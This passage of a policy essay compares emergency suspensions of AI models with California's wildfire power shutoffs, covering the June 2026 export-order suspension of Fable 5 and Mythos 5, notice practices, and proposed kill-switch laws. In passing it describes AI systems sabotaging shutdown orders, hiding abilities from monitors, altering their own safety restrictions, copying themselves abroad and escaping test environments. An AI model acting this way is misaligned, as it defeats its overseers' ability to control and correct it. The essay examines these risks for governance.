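*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, suggests a partial remedy. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Modestly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Telling people there is a 40% chance of a shutoff may therefore preserve their trust better than telling them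 only that one is possible, because they would know to expect no shutoff six times out of ten.

Nobody has a comparable record for AI, where announced suspensions are rare. A false alarm could cost an AI company more than it costs a utility, because customers can move to a competitor and stay there. That gives the company a commercial reason to keep quiet until it is sure, and by then it is usually too late to give advance notice.

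### The evening of 12 June

This is how the news reached Fable 5's users, in Eastern time:

- **1 p.m.:** The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company who spoke to Axios.
- **5:21 p.m.:** The written order arrives.
- **About 8:50 p.m.:** Claude's status page announces the suspension.
- **About 9:26 p.m.:** Amazon, which resells Claude models through its cloud service, tells its own customers.
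- **About 10 p.m.:** Users have lost access to Fable 5.

The times of the two public notices come from copies kept by the outage tracker IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), assuming its clock shows Universal Time. IsDown listed both as minor outages.

Accounts of the 90-minute deadline differ. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the Commerce Department allowed 90 minutes to comply with the written order. In the more detailed account given to Axios, the deadline was set in the phone call and passed hours before the letter arrived. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat, but officials say they had been urging it to withdraw the model since early that day.

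By either account, Anthropic knew a suspension was possible well before its customers did. If the 1 p.m. call happened as described, nearly eight hours passed before the status notice. A California utility in that position would have sent warnings throughout the afternoon.

Anthropic had some reasons not to warn users. It thought the demand was a mistake and may have hoped to talk the government out of it. If it had succeeded, a warning would have alarmed millions of people needlessly. It may also have worried about making a private dispute public while it was still negotiating. These reasons were stronger at 1 p.m. than at 5:21 p.m., when the order took effect immediately. At that point Anthropic could have posted a two-sentence warning while its engineers worked on the shutdown. Users would have had a few hours to finish or save their work, about as much time as the last warning before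 a power shutoff gives.

The notice that did go out was good on some points. In its statement, Anthropic made the scope of the suspension clear and apologised to customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic identified Opus 4.8 as one of the models still available. But the copied status notice contains only a headline and a link to the statement, and the statement gave no timeline beyond Anthropic's hope to restore access "as soon as possible".

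Customers could subscribe to the status notice for updates by email or text message. Two weeks later, when the government approved Mythos 5's return to some organisations, an Anthropic spokesperson was still saying "as quickly as possible", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That week, unnamed sources told Axios that Fable 5 could be back within days. Customers deciding whether to keep waiting learned more from the leak than from Anthropic, which may not have known any more than it said.

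Anthropic handled the end of the suspension much better. On 30 June it posted a short message, quoted by Willison (2026), saying that the controls were gone and access would start to return the next day. A longer post listed the products where Fable 5 would be back on 1 July and the temporary usage limits for subscribers. Anthropic gave no date to customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

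### How much notice companies promise for a retirement

AI companies promise far more warning when they retire a model for good. The minimum notice periods below apply to customers who build software on the models.

| Type of model | Promised notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised versions and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only 2 weeks |
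| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a notice period of 60 days, which is 960 times as long as 90 minutes. An older version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months. The company's list of retirements shows that notice fell from 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2026.

OpenAI applies its minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Preventive suspensions nearly always involve such concerns, so the minimums may not apply when users most need them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* committed the company to giving as much notice as reasonably possible in these cases, but OpenAI has since removed that sentence.

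Promises of advance notice are not always reliable, even for ordinary retirements. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. Both models appear to be generally available, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that three months' notice was shorter than the required period.

Notice can also depend on who the customer is. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, individuals had two weeks' notice, but business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI. Businesses have more to rebuild, but the shorter notice went to individuals, who included many of the people most attached to the model.

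The 60 days' notice in a retirement policy can't apply to a suspension, because a danger that can wait that long hardly warrants suspending the service. A retirement date also doesn't guarantee that a model will be available until then. Anthropic lists Fable 5 as retiring no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after its release, but the model was unavailable for 18 days of that year.

Retirement notices include the name of a replacement that customers can test beforehand, and this practice would also work for suspensions. A company could name a fallback for every model at release. Customers would then have months to test it, even if a suspension came without warning.

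### When the user is somebody else's customer

A downstream provider may buy access through a cloud company, which puts the provider's users at the end of a chain of companies. In June, news of the suspension had to go from the government to Anthropic, then to Amazon, then to a software company, and then to the person whose software had stopped working.

Each company that passes on a warning delays it. If three companies in a row each need two hours to read a notice, decide what it means and write their own, the last person hears six hours after the first company. That delay hardly matters with 60 days' notice, but with 90 minutes' notice the warning arrives four and a half hours after the service has been shut off.

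For planned retirements, warnings from companies that build on or resell a model can work well. Make, a service for automating office tasks, told its users that two Claude models would stop working on 15 June 2026, that any automation using them would fail, and which models to choose instead (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). But these companies can't promise more notice than they get from the model's developer. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, warns that it may change its notice periods to fit the schedules of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to count on an email.

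Software could pass on some of this automatically. OpenAI already lets programs look up a model's shutdown date. A similar field could show that a model is suspended, when the company expects it back and which model to use meanwhile. A request to a retired Claude model returns the error code 404, meaning "not found", which would be misleading for a model that is coming back. A suspended model could instead return 503, the standard web code for a service that is temporarily unavailable, which can include a time to try again, or 451 if it is withheld for legal reasons.

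Few laws clearly require anyone in this chain to warn the next party. The EU's AI Act comes closest, for what it calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers (the organisations using it). A deployer that suspects a danger must tell the provider and stop using the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

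The June suspension would probably have fallen outside those duties. Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic withdrew it because of an American export order, not a breach of the AI Act. The Act does require makers of general-purpose models to tell downstream providers about a model's capabilities and limits, but that information is meant to help them build products, not to warn them that the model is about to be withdrawn.

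European banks and insurers have stronger protection. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires their contracts for technology that supports critical functions to make the supplier report any development that could materially affect the service. An AI company that sells to a bank on those terms would have to tell the bank about a likely suspension. A hospital or a small software company gets such a clause only if it can negotiate one.

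HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans for the sudden loss of an AI model. A useful clause would require the supplier to give notice within a fixed time of learning that a suspension is likely, and the downstream provider to pass it on. The clause should also cover government orders, since a supplier could otherwise argue that an order excuses it from all its obligations, including giving notice. If an order forbids the supplier from disclosing it, the supplier can still announce that the service is unavailable.

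### Whether a warning helps attackers

The best reason not to announce a suspension in advance is that the announcement may prompt a rush of attacks. Attackers who know about a jailbreak will use it while they can, and others may start looking for one.

Suppose a jailbreak causes an expected $100,000 of damage an hour, and announcing a suspension triples that because attackers hurry to use it. Giving users two hours' warning then costs $600,000. If the warning saves a million users $1 each in interrupted work, it is worth $1 million, and the company should give it. If the jailbreak is ten times as dangerous, the warning costs $6 million, and the company should switch the model off immediately and tell users as it does so.

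These figures are invented, but they show that secrecy is justified only when the danger is acute, and only for the hours before the suspension. Once the model is off, users can no longer rush to use it, so the argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the other three kinds of notice.

Much of the risk in warning users comes from announcing the technical reason for the suspension rather than the suspension itself. Users need to know that the model will be off from six o'clock, but the warning can leave out which prompt gets past its safeguards.

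Software makers already warn users about flaws before revealing the details. On 25 October 2022 the OpenSSL project, which maintains encryption software used across the internet, announced that it would fix a critical flaw a week later, and it withheld the details until then. Companies could still prepare, and they used the week to find out which of their systems ran the affected version. When the fix came out, the project had downgraded the flaw and knew of nobody who had exploited it. One such case doesn't prove that these announcements are safe, and a jailbreak may be easier to find than a flaw in published code, because anyone can look for one by typing prompts.

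An AI company can also immediately block the type of request that the jailbreak relies on, with a crude filter if necessary, and then give notice of the full suspension. Rushing to use the model before the suspension would then be pointless, because the part most useful to attackers would already be closed to them. This works only if the company knows roughly what the jailbreak does.

California tells emergency services about a planned power shutoff a day before everyone else, and an AI company could give hospitals similar early notice of a suspension. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and customers who weren't told will resent it. Early notice makes most sense for the few organisations where losing the service suddenly could injure somebody.

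The company should still publish the technical reason eventually, because without it nobody can judge whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic did so unusually early, in a 12 June statement that described the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 was being switched off anyway, and if Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, describing it could do little harm. If the company had thought the technique was dangerous, it should have delayed the description until the new classifier was ready.

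### What a notice must contain

A usable notice answers six questions. The table compares them with Anthropic's statement of 12 June.

| Question | What users need | The statement of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, users and regions are affected | Both models, for all customers |
| Start | The exact time, and whether running jobs will finish | Happening now, with no exact time |
| Expected length | A range, or the earliest possible return | "As soon as possible" |
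| Fallback | A named substitute and how it differs | Other Anthropic models still available, none recommended |
| Data access | Whether users can still open and export saved work | Not mentioned |
| Next update | A time, whether or not there is news | More details within 24 hours |

Anthropic could hardly have estimated that evening how long the suspension would last, because the government had told it so little, but even a rough minimum would have been useful. In the earlier example, a user who waits for ten days loses $25 more than one who sets up the fallback on the first day. A notice to plan for at least a week would prevent that loss. If the company can't estimate even a minimum, it should say so and advise customers to switch.

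A user whose AI agent was halfway through a long task doesn't know whether the finished half still exists. A company may overlook data access in its warning because it assumes everyone knows their files are safe.

A notice that covers all six can be short:

> Model A will be unavailable to all users from 6 p.m. Eastern time today. We will stop any jobs still running then and save their progress. We expect the outage to last at least three days, and possibly two weeks. Model B is available now and handles most of the same work, but we recommend testing it before relying on it. You can still open and download your conversations and files. We are investigating a security problem and will describe it once it is fixed. Our next update will be at noon tomorrow, even if nothing has changed.

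## Who may order a suspension

A company can switch off its own service under rules it set in advance, a public authority can order it to, or the law can require a court to approve the order first. PG&E itself decided to cut power to more than 700,000 customers in October 2019. In June 2026 a government department decided on the suspension, and Anthropic carried it out. No judge approved either suspension beforehand.

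### How a utility makes the decision

In California, the utility decides whether to shut off power. PG&E designates a senior executive as the Officer in Charge for each event. Meteorologists tell the officer which lines meet the company's criteria, emergency staff report who would lose power, and the officer orders, delays or cancels the shutoff. The utility must tell the California Public Utilities Commission what it is doing but doesn't need the commission's consent.

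The commission reviews the decision afterwards. Under tests it wrote for SDG&E in 2012 and extended to the other utilities in 2018, it considers whether:

- the shutoff was necessary to protect public safety
- the utility had used other measures first, where it had any
- the utility reasonably believed that strong wind was about to bring its lines down on dry vegetation
- the utility had tried to reduce the harm to people who lost power

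This division of work suits a windstorm because forecasts change by the hour, and a regulator who had to approve each shutoff would depend on the utility's own data about its lines anyway. But a full review is slow. Batjer stepped in within a week of the October 2019 shutoff, but the commission took until June 2021, after another whole fire season, to find that the utilities had never properly weighed the harm to customers.

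Like the utility, an AI company could easily publish its criteria for a suspension and name an officer to order one. The regulator's oversight would be harder to copy. The CPUC sets PG&E's rates, can demand its records and can penalise it, and PG&E can't move its power lines to another state. No American regulator has that much power over Anthropic or OpenAI, and without such a regulator nobody could check whether the officer had decided well.

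### The order of 12 June, step by step

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. The letter did not formally order Anthropic to switch anything off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that public restrictions often follow. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

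The order worked like this:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over exports of sensitive goods and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. BIS normally changes those rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. An is-informed letter skips this and takes effect immediately.
3. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before it could send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad, or release either model to a foreign national in the United States. Permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals.
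4. Anthropic had no such licence, so on the government's reading every answer to a foreign user was now an illegal export.
5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter was secret, so lawyers at first had to guess which law the government was using. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who used to advise the Justice Department on national security, thought it was most likely the 2018 Act, as did Just Security.

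They were right. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation is an odd basis for a restriction that also covered Canadians and Danes. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

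### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a laboratory in Shanghai, it would look much like an ordinary export. But when somebody in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border.

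Inside the United States, the government relies on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The legal argument is therefore largely about whether answering a question "releases" the model.

The Harvard essay gives several reasons to think it doesn't. BIS explained in 2016 that merely being able to access a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines, as a service outside its rules. A Fable 5 user is in a similar position and never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

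The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write and read, but exclude object code, the version that a computer runs. The exclusion applies even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly. The analogy helps but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing a program, and BIS wrote its rules before anyone needed to consider distillation.

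Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items could include software for cyberattacks. Working attack code might therefore need a licence even if the model doesn't, though a harmless answer, such as a recipe, would not. To justify blocking every answer on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

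Congress seems to have had doubts too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover these users, though legislators sometimes pass a law to clarify what existing law already covers.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The two views are closer than they sound, because both pieces express doubt that remote use of a model counts as an export, and Rozenshtein was writing three days after the order and partly comparing it with an earlier government action against Anthropic that had a much weaker basis. The government's case looks strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights,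 and weakest when applied to ordinary users abroad. Unfortunately, those employees may include some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

Other laws might not have worked better. The Harvard essay considers the Treasury's sanctions powers, which have covered some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued the government over the order on 23 June, made that argument. The department lifted the controls a week later, making the question much less urgent.

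### A power that Anthropic wants the government to have

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its statement of 12 June, quoted by S&P Global, called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, according to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to stop a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

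Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 on its own, although the other three departments would review an application to restore access for even one of them.

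Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy by private letter instead of by rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

Kessler also connected the order to a supposedly voluntary scheme. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Asked how officials could get the next company to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not. An official with an undefined power to suspend can thus get considerable compliance without suspending anything, and courts will rarely have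 a chance to review how the power is used.

### Three powers designed for AI

Since July 2026, American politicians have proposed powers specifically for suspending AI models, a purpose export law was not written for. Europe already has one such power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed type of incident has occurred | An emergency involving a dangerous model | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
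| **Who decides** | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | European Commission |
| **Scope** | Any proportionate action, from blocking one account to a full shutdown | Immediate shutdown | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| **Time limit** | None | None announced | None |
| **Review** | Same department, then a federal appeals court | None announced | Hearing first unless urgent, then EU courts |
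| **Dependent users** | Notice where practicable, with backups considered when the rules are written | None announced | No specific duty |
| **Status in December 2026** | Bill | Recommendation | In force |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026 (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The details here come from the sponsor's text of 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Officials would update these definitions every year.

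The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of incident would allow an order:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
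- a system hides an ability, intention or action from whatever is monitoring it
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

Most of these require no injury, so an order could follow a minor incident and prevent a major one, but an incident must already have happened. The bill mentions a credible risk of an incident only as something for officials to consider when they write rules about what shutdown equipment companies must have. The jailbreak reported in June would almost certainly not have qualified, because it involved people testing a model that did what they asked, and nobody was hurt.

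The bill may not cover even the attack on Hugging Face, which happened days before the bill was introduced. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, but doesn't define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were in a test throughout, and the government could respond that the test ended when they got out of the test environment.

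The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied, so it could fail within a week without being reviewed. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule or for the order to end.

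A few provisions concern users who depend on the service. The company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. Officials writing the rules would have to consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. They would have no explicit duty to consider any of this when giving an order, apart from the general requirement that the action be proportionate to the incident.

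The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, does not pass it. Newer proposals have since attracted more attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, all of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released.

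On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals from a panel of four experts. The proposals would require companies to develop verified ways of shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

According to a news report, Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply only if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. As in the state's approach to power shutoffs, the operator would still act first, but the state would have a role during the event as well as afterwards. The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under the 15-day limit, officials could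 go two weeks without learning of an emergency that called for them to use the power.

The governor's announcement specifies no responsible official, time limit or right of appeal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A future bill may therefore supply some of these missing details. Legislators can introduce one from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it in January.

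If California could order suspensions, its orders could affect people far outside the state. Several of the largest AI companies are based there, and an order to shut down a model, rather than to stop offering it in California, could cut off users in Ohio and Japan who can't vote in California.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. In the Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping further supply, and recalling one can include disabling a system that customers already have.

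Surprisingly, the conditions for withdrawing or recalling a model are looser than those for requesting repairs on grounds of systemic risk. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the most capable models could do harm on a large scale across the EU. Before requesting such repairs, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. A withdrawal or recall only has to meet the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would probably still want to evaluate the model first, because it would have to defend its decision in court.

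Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the case. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes any measure, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company later. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and the normal response period would have taken up most of that time.

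These powers have applied since 2 August 2026 and are separate from the duties for high-risk systems that the Commission has proposed to postpone. They concern the EU market, so a company could comply by blocking European users and leaving the model on elsewhere. OpenAI responded similarly when Italy acted in 2023, blocking users in Italy but not in other countries.

### What the proposals leave unclear

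In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover, and when it would be justified.

Lieu's bill names a decision-maker, so it holds up fairly well against the first of these complaints. It also specifies when an order is allowed, though that is too late for some dangers. The European rules are clear about who holds the power but vague about when it can be used. For California, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" is a judgement, not a measurement, and makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger". Any emergency law needs some judgement, but it can require the official to write down the evidence. California's tests for power shutoffs also involve judgement,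 and the CPUC could apply them because the utilities had to file reports.

The scope of an order is the hardest of the three to settle in a statute. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that an AI system can be interrupted at many points, including the user's account, the network connection, a single chip or a whole data centre. A different organisation may control each point, and it need not be the company that made the model. The paper recommends that officials establish where the trouble comes from, which interruption would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry it out, and how anyone will check that it worked.

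An order to Anthropic is enough if the danger is a jailbreak of a model on Anthropic's servers, but it may have no effect on an agent that has copied itself to rented machines in another country.

### The case for leaving it to the company

A company can suspend its own service faster than an official can. OpenAI says it can halt the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A company also knows which safeguards failed, can read its own logs, and can often block one kind of request instead of the whole model. On 12 June, officials had no comparable controls and used a tool that sorted people by nationality.

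The conflict of interest is equally obvious. A utility's finances favour suspending too readily, and an AI company's favour waiting too long.

Outside auditors only partly solve this. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so they keep getting work. Newsom's panel suggests the state might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure.

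A company may also lack evidence that the government has. In June, officials suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic says the White House didn't mention this when they discussed the jailbreak. This is a good argument for letting a public authority order a suspension, though sometimes a confidential briefing would be enough, because a company that knew which account to worry about could close it.

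### The case against trusting the government

Officials who can switch off a product can use that power against companies they dislike. This administration's history with Anthropic gives reason to worry about that. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its systems for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After a dispute over those terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Newsday, the label effectively kept Anthropic out of certain military contracts until a judge temporarily blocked it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation against protected speech.

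When the export controls followed in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

None of this proves that the June order was political. Amazon's researchers had found a real technique, whatever its importance. The order came from a different department, which lifted the controls in under three weeks. But the letter was secret and gave no technical explanation, so it would have looked the same if the motive had been revenge. The best safeguard may be to make officials apply one written test to every comparable model, so that when they issue an order against a single company, they have to explain why its competitors passed.

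Officials can also make honest mistakes in either direction. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly loose controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while overly strict ones push customers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He sees no reliable way to avoid both problems. Even if the danger was real, a foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to buy its next model elsewhere.

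### What a judge could add

American courts may become involved whatever Congress decides. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether officials could cut the electricity to a data centre if an AI system there escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that if the companies refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the power might not work, because on-site backup supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

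Requiring a judge's approval in advance protects against political misuse but delays the suspension. How much the delay matters depends on the danger. In the earlier example, a jailbreak causes an expected loss of $66 million a day, and suspending the model costs $50 million a day. Waiting a day to approve a justified suspension therefore costs the difference, $16 million. Wrongly suspending a harmless model for 18 days costs $900 million. The wait is worthwhile if the judge stops at least one such mistake in every 57 requests.

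If the expected loss were $1 billion a day, each day spent waiting for a court would cost $950 million, and more than half of all suspension requests would have to be mistaken to justify the wait. In that case the government should act first and go to court afterwards. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, a wrongful suspension would cost at most $150 million, and an urgent one could begin immediately.

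The arrangements can therefore be combined. The company's named officer would normally decide, under published rules. If the officer refused, or if the evidence was too secret to share, a public authority could order a suspension for up to 72 hours, and only a judge could extend it. This adds a court to Rasser's proposal, in which independent experts would check the government's finding under set deadlines.

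Although judges know little about jailbreaks, they could assess the government's case for a suspension without testing one. American judges already examine classified evidence in private when the government asks to carry out surveillance. A judge could ask whether anyone competent had reproduced the problem, whether officials had considered blocking just one kind of request, who would be harmed by losing the model, and whether a rival's model did the same thing. Judging by the public record, the government would have struggled to answer several of these questions on Monday 15 June.

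## Who answers for a wrong decision

An operator or an official can get a suspension wrong in three ways:

1. suspending when the danger did not justify it
2. leaving the service on when the danger did justify a suspension
3. suspending for a good reason but doing it badly

The first two are errors only if the decision was unreasonable given the information available at the time. A shutoff may still have been right even if no branch fell that night.

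California law punishes utilities' shutoff errors very unequally. A utility that leaves the power on and starts a fire can owe billions of dollars. One that carries out a shutoff badly can expect a penalty in the millions. One that shuts off the power needlessly has paid little so far, partly because that error is hard to prove. PG&E plainly carried out its autumn 2019 shutoffs badly, and they may also have been needless, since the company had not properly weighed the harm to its customers.

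### What PG&E paid for autumn 2019

In 2021 the CPUC penalised PG&E $106 million for how it had carried out the shutoffs, mostly for failures to notify customers. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits, after Governor Newsom demanded $100 for each household and $250 for each small business. The commission subtracted those credits, which left $20 million. CPUC explains how PG&E's shareholders had to pay it:

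- $12.185 million in bill credits for customers in the affected areas
- $6.4 million in bill credits for Medical Baseline customers in those areas
- $1.418 million for a PG&E programme that helps disabled customers get backup batteries

The first item comes to at most $17 for each of the 700,000 or more customers in the largest shutoff. The earlier credits were larger. Wara's estimate that households lost $65 million in total suggests that the $100 credit roughly covered an average household's loss in that shutoff. The $250 credit covered a much smaller share of small businesses' losses. Even if all 700,000 customers had been small businesses, their credits would have totaled $175 million, about 7% of what Wara thought small businesses had lost.

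About four-fifths of the penalty was therefore money PG&E had already paid under political pressure. According to CBS News' *PG&E Fined $106 Million For Violating Guidelines During Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021), the company admitted that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve" and said it had since substantially improved its notices and website.

The commission's separate decision of June 2021 covered all three large utilities. Besides making them give up revenue from power they didn't sell, the commission ordered them to:

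- meet regularly to share what they had learned
- train everyone involved in planning shutoffs in the state's common emergency procedures
- report every year on how well they were following the rules
- help design a standard form for the report after each shutoff

Some of the faults behind these orders were basic. The CPUC found that Southern California Edison had published illegible shutoff maps and failed to communicate about the shutoffs in languages other than English.

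In that decision the commission thought a financial remedy was appropriate but was "reluctant to impose monetary penalties". It wanted utilities to run shutoffs safely but still be willing to use them. A fine big enough to make a utility careful might also discourage it from shutting off a dangerous line.

### Why customers could not sue

Anthony Gantner sued PG&E for $2.5 billion in 2019 on behalf of the Californians who had lost power that autumn. The claimed losses included spoiled food, lack of running water and lost business. Gantner argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. Gantner did not argue that the shutoffs were unnecessary or broke the commission's rules.

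A shutoff can be the right decision on the day and still be needed only because the company failed to maintain its equipment. None of the three errors quite describes this case. An AI company could be in the same position if it released a model with poor safeguards and had to suspend it as a result.

The California Supreme Court unanimously blocked the suit in November 2023. As Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, explains, one state law lets people sue a utility for unlawful acts, while another stops most courts from interfering with the commission's work. The second law bars a suit if the commission has authority over the subject, has used that authority, and would be hindered by the suit. The two sides disagreed only about the last of these. The court found that Gantner's suit would hinder the commission in several ways:

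- The commission wants utilities to decide on a shutoff by weighing the risks to public safety. If they also had to fear damages, they might leave the power on to protect themselves.
- The commission already reviews shutoffs, and a jury would have to review them again, perhaps by different standards. Gantner's complaint relied on a wind threshold of 92 mph, but the commission says it has declined to make wind speed decisive.
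- Legal costs, or a rush to repair the grid faster than planned, could upset the electricity rates that the commission sets.

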